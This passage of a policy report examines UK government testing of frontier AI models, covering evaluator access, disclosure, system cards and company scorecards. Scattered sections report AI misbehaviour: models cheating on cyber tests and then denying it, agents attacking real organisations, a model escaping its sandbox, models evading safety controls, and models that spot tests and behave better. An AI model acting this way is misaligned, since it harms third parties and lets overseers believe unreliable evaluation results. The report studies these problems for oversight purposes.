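Later work found the same effect in software engineering and mathematics, but not on a set of health questions, where models soon stopped improving. Extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. In *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher token limit than older ones, so tests with a fixed limit also miss some of the progress between generations. Over the previous year, the estimated trend in task length was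 about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

If a model's score is still rising when it reaches its token budget, the result is only a lower bound on its ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers report scores across a range of budgets and compare generations of models at the same budgets. A company's threshold of "60% of the hacking tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the token budget.

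AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time, because without it the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but a company checking a model against a threshold needs to know how well the model does with as much computing as a determined attacker would buy. A company that bases its safety decision on a published trend score will underestimate the danger.

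The tests are also becoming too easy. In May 2026 AISI had only six tasks that it expected to take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low limit. The longest task was 12 hours, so the later estimate of 14 hours is probably partly extrapolated. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

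#### Tests that overstate ability

A model can also get a high score by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some looked for the answers online, and others attacked systems outside the task. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that the developer's training methods matter more than ability.

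Models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted it as well, so AISI reads the transcripts of the tests whose results it publishes, with help from an automated monitor. It believes that no successful cheating has affected those results. This review is slow, and companies' release dates may not leave enough time for it.

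Transcripts also reveal more ordinary faults. In October 2025, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reported refusals and problems with tools in a review of 6,390 transcripts. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it, so the pass rate alone can make a capable model look weak.

Testing has also become dangerous in a way that the government did not anticipate in its testing practices. Its main security concern there was that someone might steal or leak a model during outside testing. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why the model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on. AISI has since tightened the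 security of its tests and says more work remains.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. This matters most for controllability, because those tests are supposed to show what a model does when left to choose. AISI asked two Anthropic models afterwards whether they had been in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so counting only those remarks in the transcripts would have wrongly suggested that the problem was shrinking.

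NAAIMES advises testers to report when a model remarks that it is being tested, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that there is no established way to measure this yet. It mainly covers automated tests of capability and leaves out red teaming, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, so there is still much less agreement about how to test for controllability than about how to run a benchmark.

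## Giving outside evaluators access

AISI can test a model that is on sale much as any customer could, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test one before release or without its safeguards. The UK government therefore asked companies to let independent evaluators test their models throughout development. Testing before release mattered most because the results could still influence decisions a company cannot reverse. The government expected the evaluators to bring knowledge the companies lacked and to make the companies more accountable.

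### The conditions set in 2023

The government said evaluators should be independent and should understand both AI and the harm they are testing for. A specialist in computer security may be a poor judge of psychological harm, so the government wanted expertise in many fields, including fairness and catastrophic risk. It suggested confidentiality agreements to protect commercial information, and a secure environment with vetted officials for tests that touch on national security. It left open who should choose and pay the evaluators, although a company that does both can stop hiring those who report too many problems.

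The government asked companies to give evaluators "sufficient time", and more time for models that are riskier or harder to test, but it did not suggest a number of days.

Evaluators should also be able to fine-tune the model, because anyone who gets hold of the weights can do so. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may stop refusing after a little extra training. Evaluators who can only prompt the finished model will not discover how dangerous a leak or an open release would be. Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computing power, and the government suggested that companies might provide the infrastructure.

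The government wanted companies to give evaluators versions of the model without safety measures where possible. Users often find "jailbreaks", which are ways round a model's safeguards. With an unprotected version, evaluators can see what the model could do if jailbroken, without having to find a jailbreak themselves. Otherwise, they might fail to find one in two weeks of trying when a more patient attacker would have succeeded.

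The government also wanted evaluators to have access to model families. Developers often build several models that differ in only one or two respects, such as size, training data or the computing power used to train them. Testing the whole family lets an evaluator see how a dangerous ability grows and estimate how capable the next model will be. The government asked for access to "internal metrics" too, but did not specify which. A likely example is the developer's record of how the model improved during training.

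A chatbot usually consists of more than one model. Smaller models may filter the questions and answers, and plug-ins may let the main model browse the web or run code. A red team that can attack only the main model will miss weaknesses in the filters, so the government wanted evaluators to study every component where possible. It added that companies had to balance this access against protecting information that would help people bypass the defences.

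The government recommended that evaluators be free to discuss their results, so that governments, users and other developers could act on them. But it allowed broad exceptions for information that was proprietary, would harm competition, or might cause substantial harm if it spread. A company could try to claim that an embarrassing result was proprietary or would harm competition, and the government did not say who would settle such disputes.

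### Theft and leaks

The government's main reason for limiting access was that someone might steal or leak the model, which is more likely if evaluators download it onto their own hardware. The government suggested that evaluators who could not guarantee adequate security use the model only through an interface that prevents copying. This is typically an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The government also mentioned thorough identity checks on evaluators and watermarks in copies of the model.

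These are good reasons for a company to keep the weights on its own computers. They are weaker reasons for refusing to let evaluators fine-tune the model or test a version without safeguards, because a company can offer both through an interface. Some research needs deeper access, such as studying the activity inside a model while it answers. The company can build an interface that supports this or let the evaluators work on its premises.

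Evaluators also hold dangerous information of their own. AISI acknowledged in October 2024 that its work might produce systems riskier than the ones it received, and that it knew how to bring out harmful abilities and remove safeguards. It divides its staff into groups with different levels of access, lists the members of each, and uses code names for the companies and for each pre-release test. Specialists regularly try to break into its systems to find weaknesses. These precautions are aimed at people and would do little to restrain an AI agent that attacks outside systems during a test, as agents at AISI did in 2026.

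### What AISI wanted after a year of testing

In the same October 2024 paper, AISI described what it had learned about access from experience. The table compares its requests with the government's list. AISI did not present them as a revision of that list, and any experienced tester might have asked for many of the same things.

| Subject | The government's list, October 2023 | AISI, October 2024 | Change |
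|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and expertise | Independent evaluators from many fields | No specific request | Left out |
| Time | "Sufficient", and more for riskier models | Enough to test, check the results and report to the company before release | Sharpened |
| Fine-tuning | Secure fine-tuning, perhaps on infrastructure the company provides | Fine-tuning through an API | Kept |
| Versions without safety measures | Access where possible | A "helpful-only" version, the release version, and safeguards that testers can switch on and off | Sharpened |
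| Model families and internal metrics | Access to both | The company's own test results, but no model families | Mostly left out |
| Components of the deployed system | All of them, where possible | Control over safeguards and information about them | Partly kept |
| Discussing results | Freedom to share, with exceptions | No request for a right to publish | Left out |
| Technical discussions | No request for regular meetings | Regular meetings before and during testing | Added |
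| Logging | No request | Guarantees that the company will not log the tests | Added |

A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The release version is trained to do both and usually has separate filters around it. The government's phrase "versions of the model that lack safety mitigations" could cover removing either the refusal training or the filters. AISI wanted to control the two separately, which lets evaluators work out how much protection each provides.

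Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests to a system and it blocks 98. When they switch off the filters, the model refuses only 60. They then switch the filters back on and use the helpful-only version of the model, which isn't trained to refuse, and the filters catch 95. The filters therefore stop more requests than the model's training does. If the two layers fail independently, 40% of requests get past the training and 5% of those get past the filters, which gives the 2% that succeeded at first. A thief who runs the stolen weights without the filters would succeed with 40 requests out of 100, and probably more after some fine-tuning. Testers couldn't learn this from the first result alone.

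AISI wanted to hold its technical discussions with the company staff who knew most about testing the model. These staff could explain which techniques brought out the model's abilities and what safeguards the company planned, and share internal results for AISI to check its own against. This could save a good deal of time, since evaluators with only a couple of weeks would not have to rediscover how to prompt the model. The risk is that evaluators come to rely on the company's view of where to look.

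The request not to log AISI's questions protects the tests. If a company records the questions, it could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then score well without being any safer. But logs also help a company notice misuse of an unprotected model, so a company that agrees not to keep them has to trust AISI to watch its own testers and agents.

AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model that closely resembles the one the company plans to release. This would give AISI more time, but the results would apply to the released model only if the two were similar enough, and AISI did not yet know how to define or check sufficient similarity.

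AISI gave no reason for leaving out the other conditions. As a government body, it may have assumed its own independence. It is harder to explain why AISI left out model families, given its interest in forecasting.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The testing agreement of 2 November 2023 was much vaguer than either list. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, did not take part. According to the UK government's record of the session, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that testing should take place before and after release. The text includes no promise from any company to hand over a particular model, and no deadlines or levels of access.

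Politicians described the agreement in stronger terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. The following year, the House of Commons science committee went further, saying that developers had agreed to "submit new models to the AI Safety Institute", as quoted in UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

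The companies may have promised more than is in the text. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) describes a voluntary pre-summit commitment by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give AISI access to their latest models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet done so. The published agreement is too vague to establish whether they had broken a promise.

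When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problems with access, a government spokesperson replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". The science committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing. This would have required a clearer agreement but no new law, because a company could reasonably dispute that it had broken a commitment it never made in writing.

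Access improved later that year. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that by November 2024 AISI had evaluated 16 models, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it to test their most advanced ones. The 16 may include models that were already public, since AISI tested those too.

### Whether voluntary testing can provide assurance

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that had contributed to the 2023 list, argued in May 2024 that AISI's approach was failing to provide assurance that AI systems were safe. It had interviewed dozens of people who worked on AI evaluation or on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals.

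The institute's first objections concern the tests. A company can train a model on the test questions or choose the evaluations that suit it. The company can also change the model after testing, and even small changes may override its safety features. The institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one version and the public uses another. Finally, a model's safety depends on how people use it, so a test of GPT-4 reveals little about an app built on it. A regulator testing an aircraft engine, by contrast, has a good idea of the conditions in which the engine will operate.

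The institute then criticised the voluntary system. Companies could refuse access, and when they granted it, AISI usually got an API and could not examine the training data. Many evaluators said current practices suited companies better than the public. Above all, AISI could not block a release or attach conditions to it. The institute compared this to a system in which drug companies set the standards for their own trials and regulators cannot refuse approval. It wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to keep unsafe products off the market. It expected an effective system to cost more than £100 million a year, possibly funded by an industry levy.

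Legal powers would solve only some of these problems. A law could require a company to submit the version it intends to release, which would prevent it from having one version tested and releasing another. AISI's idea of testing proxies would make that problem worse. But a law would not make laboratory tests of a general-purpose model any better at predicting what happens when a hospital or a bank uses it. To improve those predictions, the institute wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular industries.

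In February 2024, three months before this criticism, AISI had already called itself a "secondary check" and a "supplementary layer of oversight". It kept to that position, writing in October that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. In November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates.'"

The two sides therefore agree that AISI's tests do not show a model to be safe, but they disagree about how useful the tests are without powers of enforcement. A company can fix a weakness that AISI reports even if AISI cannot force it to, so the Ada Lovelace Institute goes too far in calling such testing "meaningless" if nobody can block a dangerous model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. The institute's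 argument about access is stronger. Even a secondary check has to take place, and under a voluntary system a company can skip it for the model that needs it most.

### How access broke down in 2026

In September 2026 the US government interrupted AISI's access to new models. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly adds that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

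The policy did not clearly contradict what governments had agreed at Bletchley. They had recognised their role in ensuring outside tests of models "developed within their countries", which gave the United States the primary role for most of the models that AISI wanted to see. They also planned to share results with countries where a model would be used, but only when they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

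The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption may have been longer. Even 17 days is longer than AISI's standard tests take. The reversal allowed the companies to share their models again but did not require them to.

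On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the same issue in *Guardrails for growth*. It praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

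By November 2024, the government was planning to give AISI a basis in law, which Ilott and Leung then called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later, AISI still could not compel a company to share a model. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and preferred to help the industry develop technical standards.

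A British law might not be enough. The committee noted that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, outside UK jurisdiction. The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed making access a condition of doing business in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. That would give companies a strong reason to cooperate and a legal basis for resisting an informal request from Washington. But if the US government insisted, a company might have to delay its British release. The institute wanted Britain to coordinate its rules with the United States and the EU, whose code of practice has its own access rules.

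Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI relied less on early access. They suggest that AISI help set requirements for British firms that test AI, particularly for critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. This would bring testing closer to where people use AI, as the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted, but it would not help AISI find a dangerous ability before a model's release.

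### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier AI companies committed to hosting "embedded" evaluators, independent people who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, points out that most outside testing had examined models through external interfaces before release, although much of the risk now depends on how companies use and supervise their models internally. An embedded evaluator can read internal documents, question staff and check whether the monitoring of AI agents works.

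This also eases the conflict between access and security, because evaluators work at the company and the weights don't have to leave it. But it poses a greater threat to independence, since people who share an office with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear procedures for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims made by the developer and publish what they find. It warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

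The September commitments were voluntary, like the Bletchley agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such arrangements law. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

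The proposal would make compulsory much of what the UK government only suggested in 2023. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow time for all three of AISI's tiers of testing, and would come before the model began to influence its successor. The power to block training would apply before a model is finished, so in that respect it goes further than the control over releases that the Ada Lovelace Institute demanded.

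Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some force, because Anthropic could pay for evaluators and endure long waits more easily than a small competitor could. Much would depend on which companies the law counted as frontier companies and on who appointed the evaluators. If Congress passed such a law and gave the job to American agencies, AISI would still need permission to see the models.

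## Reporting what the tests found

A company's testers and outside evaluators may learn a lot about a model, but everyone else depends on what they disclose. The guidance covers disclosure in its third process, model reporting and information sharing, and compares the reports to medicine leaflets and nutritional labels on food. Governments would get the fullest reports, starting before training, and other groups would get less information.

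### Who learns what, and when

The table shows what the UK government suggested a company might tell each group. Information about the company as a whole, rather than a stage in a model's development, has its own column.

| Recipient | At any time | Before training | During training | At release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | How the company manages risk; incidents and near misses | The model's purpose, design and data; the computing power planned; why training is safe enough; test plans and expected dangerous capabilities | Test results at each checkpoint; changes to the model, the plan or the risks | A full account of the model, its tests, risks and safeguards |
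| Other AI companies | Good practice; lessons from tests; some details of incidents | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever helps them to test or audit, case by case | Possibly much of what government gets | Possibly much of what government gets | Possibly much of what government gets |
| Users | None specified | None specified | None specified | Suitable and forbidden uses |
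| The public | Summaries of risk management and of incidents | None specified | None specified | A model card or similar report, without sensitive details |

Until release, only governments and perhaps some evaluators would hear about a particular model. The report before training is the most demanding, because the company would have to use evidence from smaller models to explain why the training run was safe enough to start. But the government did not propose that anybody approve the explanation, so the company could carry on even if an official found it unconvincing and objected.

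The early report is more useful when officials compare it with later ones. A company would state before training which dangerous capabilities it expected, then report at each checkpoint what it had found and whether that surprised it. Suppose it predicts that a model will solve 20–30% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 45%. Even if that is below the company's threshold of 60%, officials learn that its forecast was too low and that they should trust the next one less.

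### Incidents and near misses

Companies would tell the authorities about any security breach, and about any case in which an AI system, released or not, caused or nearly caused substantial harm. Covering unreleased systems turned out to be sensible, since the model that got round OpenAI's network restrictions in September 2026 was a research model.

An incident report could cover what happened, where, when it began and ended, which models and people it affected, who was responsible for the response, and how the company could have avoided the incident. Companies would report the most serious incidents as soon as possible. They could also publish an outline. The EU and California have since passed laws that require some reporting.

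The government did not define "substantial" harm or set a deadline, which leaves many borderline cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one. During outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it "for transparency". The incident probably did not come close to causing substantial harm, and whether it counts as a breach of Anthropic's own security may depend on whose sandbox it was, so a company could have kept quiet about it and still claimed to follow the practice.

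### What to record about a test

The government wanted companies releasing a model to report how they had tested it as well as what they had found. A finding of no danger is weak evidence that a model is safe if testers hardly looked for any.

The time and resources spent on testing show how hard the testers looked. Two people working for two days may easily miss something that ten people would find in a month. Computing power also matters, since a model's score can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use.

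The testers' expertise matters most when they find nothing. If software engineers fail to get useful advice about growing a virus, the model may not have given any, or the engineers may not have recognised it. Testers' independence can affect which tests they choose and how they word an awkward result, so a reader needs to know who paid them and whether the company could change their report.

How much a reassuring result covers depends on the access the testers had. If the company doesn't say what access it gave, readers may assume that a test of the finished product also covered the model without its safeguards.

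The government also asked for the expected limitations of each evaluation. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the test is bad at detecting it, and the people who ran the test usually know best which is more likely. Without the results themselves, readers can only accept or reject the company's conclusion. They can't compare the model with its predecessor or decide that they would have set a different threshold.

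Finally, companies would describe the model's capabilities and risks before and after they added safety measures. Two models might each give useful answers to 5% of dangerous questions with safeguards in place, while without them one would still answer 5% and the other 80%. The two products would look equally safe, but the second model would be far more dangerous if somebody stole it or found a way round its filters.

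The government did not ask companies to say which version of a model each evaluator had tested or which evaluators they had turned away, and both omissions have since mattered.

### A system card from 2026

Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of these limits for vetted users.

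The card is unusually detailed and runs to more than 200 pages, so many people will read only the executive summary and the introduction. The table compares those two sections with the government's items. It also includes METR's summary of its own evaluation, which is in the card.

| Item | Supplied | Missing from the executive summary and introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Time and resources | METR had access for 10 business days | Time, staff and computing power for Anthropic's own tests |
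| Expertise | METR's evaluators are AI safety researchers | The qualifications of Anthropic's testers |
| Independence | Anthropic ran most tests itself; METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit its summary | The terms on which other outsiders worked |
| Access | METR used an API and could see the model's reasoning; outside testers had versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both | Which tester had which version |
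| Limitations | Several, including a test that Anthropic called inconclusive | Whether the model recognised tests, and what difference this made |
| Results | Findings on risks, behaviour and abilities, some of them unfavourable | Most of the scores |
| Before and after safety measures | Some findings for versions with different safeguards | Paired scores from the same test |

Anthropic is most open about its results. It raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and somewhat more likely to respond badly to a single harmful request.

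Some of the figures are hard to interpret, however. Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety controls, or starting other agents with their permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it examined. The executive summary does not give the number of responses examined. If it was 10 million, there could have been almost 1,000 such cases.

The inconclusive test was about influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic discounted the score because the test seemed to have become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Readers at least know the reason and can disagree with it. A more cautious company might have treated the threshold as met until a better test showed otherwise.

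The description of METR's work shows why a report of test results should include how independent the testers were and what access they had. In its executive summary, Anthropic judges the risk from automated AI research to be low and adds that METR's testing produced findings consistent with this. But METR (2026) relied mainly on what it knew of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic and METR drew on much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears in the executive summary.

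Anthropic also does not mention AISI in the executive summary or introduction. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The government had asked companies to report the outside evaluations that took place, so a company can fully comply with that request without telling readers that an experienced evaluator never saw the model.

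It is also hard to tell which results show the model before safety measures. The executive summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, while the introduction describes it as having "no safeguards", although Anthropic also tested a separate "helpful-only" version without any. For each test, Anthropic chose Mythos or Fable depending on the context and noted which one it had used. Readers can therefore interpret a single score, but they need the scores for both on the same test to know how much the safeguards achieve.

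The card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and raised similar problems. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on 23 September, from an early snapshot of the model, and referred readers to a later assessment based on much more of Anthropic's internal information. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how Anthropic dealt with models that recognise tests. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that this recognition had influenced a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse the model behaved as a result. Without that estimate, readers can't correct for the possibility that the audit is misleading.

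### What companies and evaluators keep back

Companies have good reason to leave some details out of their reports. Reporting that a model can help with biological weapons warns governments and customers, but publishing the prompts that brought out this ability would also help attackers. The UK government therefore suggested that summary results could be public while detailed elicitation techniques might stay private. It was also wary of detailed accounts of how a company had built a model, since these could help others build a similar one.

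Commercial secrecy is harder to assess from outside. The government included a detailed description of the training data among the items to report at release, but also gave it as an example of what to remove from the public version. Officials would still see it, and could share what they learned with the industry in anonymous or combined form. In its card, Anthropic describes its data as a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text from other models, a description that probably also fits most of its competitors' data.

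One sentence of the guidance went too far by advising companies to redact information that "exposes the capabilities or vulnerabilities of the model". Taken literally, this would remove the test results that the public report was supposed to contain. The government presumably meant details that would help someone exploit a dangerous capability.

A company that decides for itself what is too sensitive to publish will be tempted to withhold whatever is embarrassing. The government suggested that companies write policies on what to share, perhaps overseen by an independent panel of experts, and warned against rules so strict that they cause "excessive opacity". Some companies now explain their redactions. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with parts removed, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

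Another reason for evaluators' secrecy is that companies could game their tests by training models on the questions. In February 2024, AISI announced that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It also planned to publish only "a select portion" of its results, subject to restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list, where the government wanted evaluators to be able to share and discuss their results unless there was a reason not to. The two sets of exceptions are similar, but AISI never promised to publish everything outside them. A reader who sees five results cannot tell whether AISI ran five tests or fifty, or whether the unpublished results were worse. AISI could solve much of this by listing all its tests and marking the results it withheld.

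The risk that companies will game the tests is a good reason to hide the questions, but not the whole method. When AISI (2024) published its first results in May 2024, it explained that it measured whether models complied with harmful requests, answered questions correctly and completed tasks. A language model graded some of the answers, and AISI compared its grades with human grades where necessary. None of this would help a company cheat. AISI has since published far more about its methods, including its token budgets and how it sets up tests.

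Companies now publish some of AISI's findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily overseers can monitor it. Readers can find these results in one place, but the developer controls the document.

SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, published its own account of testing an OpenAI model, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). According to the report, SecureBio received access on 26 October, 22 days before release, and delivered preliminary findings after four days. It tested versions with full safeguards, with the biological filters switched off, and with no biological safeguards. The versions with full safeguards always refused to help users evade screening, but an early version with the filters off rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

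Anyone testing only the protected product would have missed this weakness. SecureBio's account includes dates, access, versions and results with different safeguards, which is most of what the UK government had asked for, without revealing how to make a weapon.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A report can also come too late to be much use. On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use, but published no information about safety tests at the time, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into full production.

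On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported critics' complaints that Google had broken its public commitments, including those it made at the White House in July 2023. Google later published a six-page model card. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google promised a more detailed technical report when the final version was fully available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the documentation "meager".

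A longer report appeared in late June, three months after the first release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its pledges. Fortune (2025) reported that they also asked the company to define deployment to include any model the public could use, whatever its label.

The UK government counted public release through an API as large-scale deployment and wanted the report "at the point of deployment", so by that standard Google was late from the first day. Google had a reasonable argument for waiting, because an experimental model may change and a report on it could soon be out of date. But people were already using the model and could already misuse it. It is less clear that Google broke a promise, since the 2023 list was voluntary and the pledges, including those from Seoul, were ambiguous about timing.

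Other companies were also publishing less. Fortune found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. The UK government's definition of frontier AI covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company could use this argument to release a very capable model without a report if it already had a better one.

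## Judging a company against the list

The government wanted readers to compare companies' safety policies with its list. Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues had scored the six companies whose policies came out on 27 October 2023. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published the results, and MIRI cited them on the eve of the summit.

### The Leverhulme review

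The group included academics from Oxford and Cambridge, specialists in AI regulation and forecasting, and people who work on language model security. For each of the 42 practices, a company got 2 points if its published policy met the practice, 1 if it might, and 0 if it did not. At least two people assigned and checked every score. The group then converted the totals, out of 84, into percentages and grades, from A for 90% or more down to F for less than 50%.

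| Company | Score | Grade | What the reviewers praised | Where it lost most points |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Responsible capability scaling | Data input controls and audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | A dedicated team that handles requests to use data | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Security controls | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Safety research | Responsible capability scaling |
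| Amazon | 58% | E | Physical security of data centres | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Research on risks | Security controls; preventing misuse |

The scores are now out of date. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost most of their points because they had not yet published a policy on capability scaling, and Microsoft only referred to the one OpenAI was drafting. All three have since published such policies.

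Anthropic seems to have lost points because it misread the heading on data as meaning user data, and so did not describe how it collected or audited its training data. The government's summary of its request does mention training data, but Anthropic's low marks are still weak evidence about what the company did with its data.

Meta's low score reflects its decision to let anyone download its models. The six practices on misuse account for 12 of the 84 points, and a company that releases its model weights cannot follow many of those practices.

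None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine their training data, or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly if people misuse it badly. None did particularly well at sharing information with governments. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which made the reviewers suspect that the government had worded it too loosely. They were probably right, because the practice lists ten subjects, from interpretability to crime, without suggesting how much work a company should do on any of them.

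The reviewers concluded that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices, but that figure is a share of the points, which can differ from the share of practices met. If the totals are whole numbers, Anthropic got 69 points, which could mean clearly meeting 27 practices and possibly meeting the other 15, or clearly meeting 34, possibly meeting one and failing seven. A company that possibly met every practice but clearly met none would score 50%, more than Meta did.

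Small differences between companies mean very little. One point is worth 1.2 percentage points, so a single "maybe" separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Scorers often disagree by more than that. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 companies a yes or no on each of 30 indicators, and its two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%. The Leverhulme group had three marks to choose from and was scoring practices that are often vague, so it is safest to treat the three companies as tied.

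The reviewers also described the 42 practices as "best practice" that companies "should be following", although the UK Government's press release had said that best practices for frontier AI had "not yet been established". A zero in the review therefore means that a company's policy did not cover something on a voluntary list, not that the company broke a promise.

### How counting practices equally distorts the total

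Model evaluation has four practices, worth 8 of the 84 points. A company that failed all four and met everything else would score

(84 − 8) ÷ 84 = 90.5%

This score is an A on the review's scale and is higher than any of the six companies scored. But the company would not have evaluated its models properly at any stage or given independent evaluators access to them.

Such a company is unlikely to exist. Without tests, it could hardly assess a model's risks or tell whether the model had reached a threshold, so careful reviewers would also take off points for capability scaling. But reviewers who work from written policies might miss the problem, because a company can promise to respect thresholds without explaining how it will measure whether a model has reached them.

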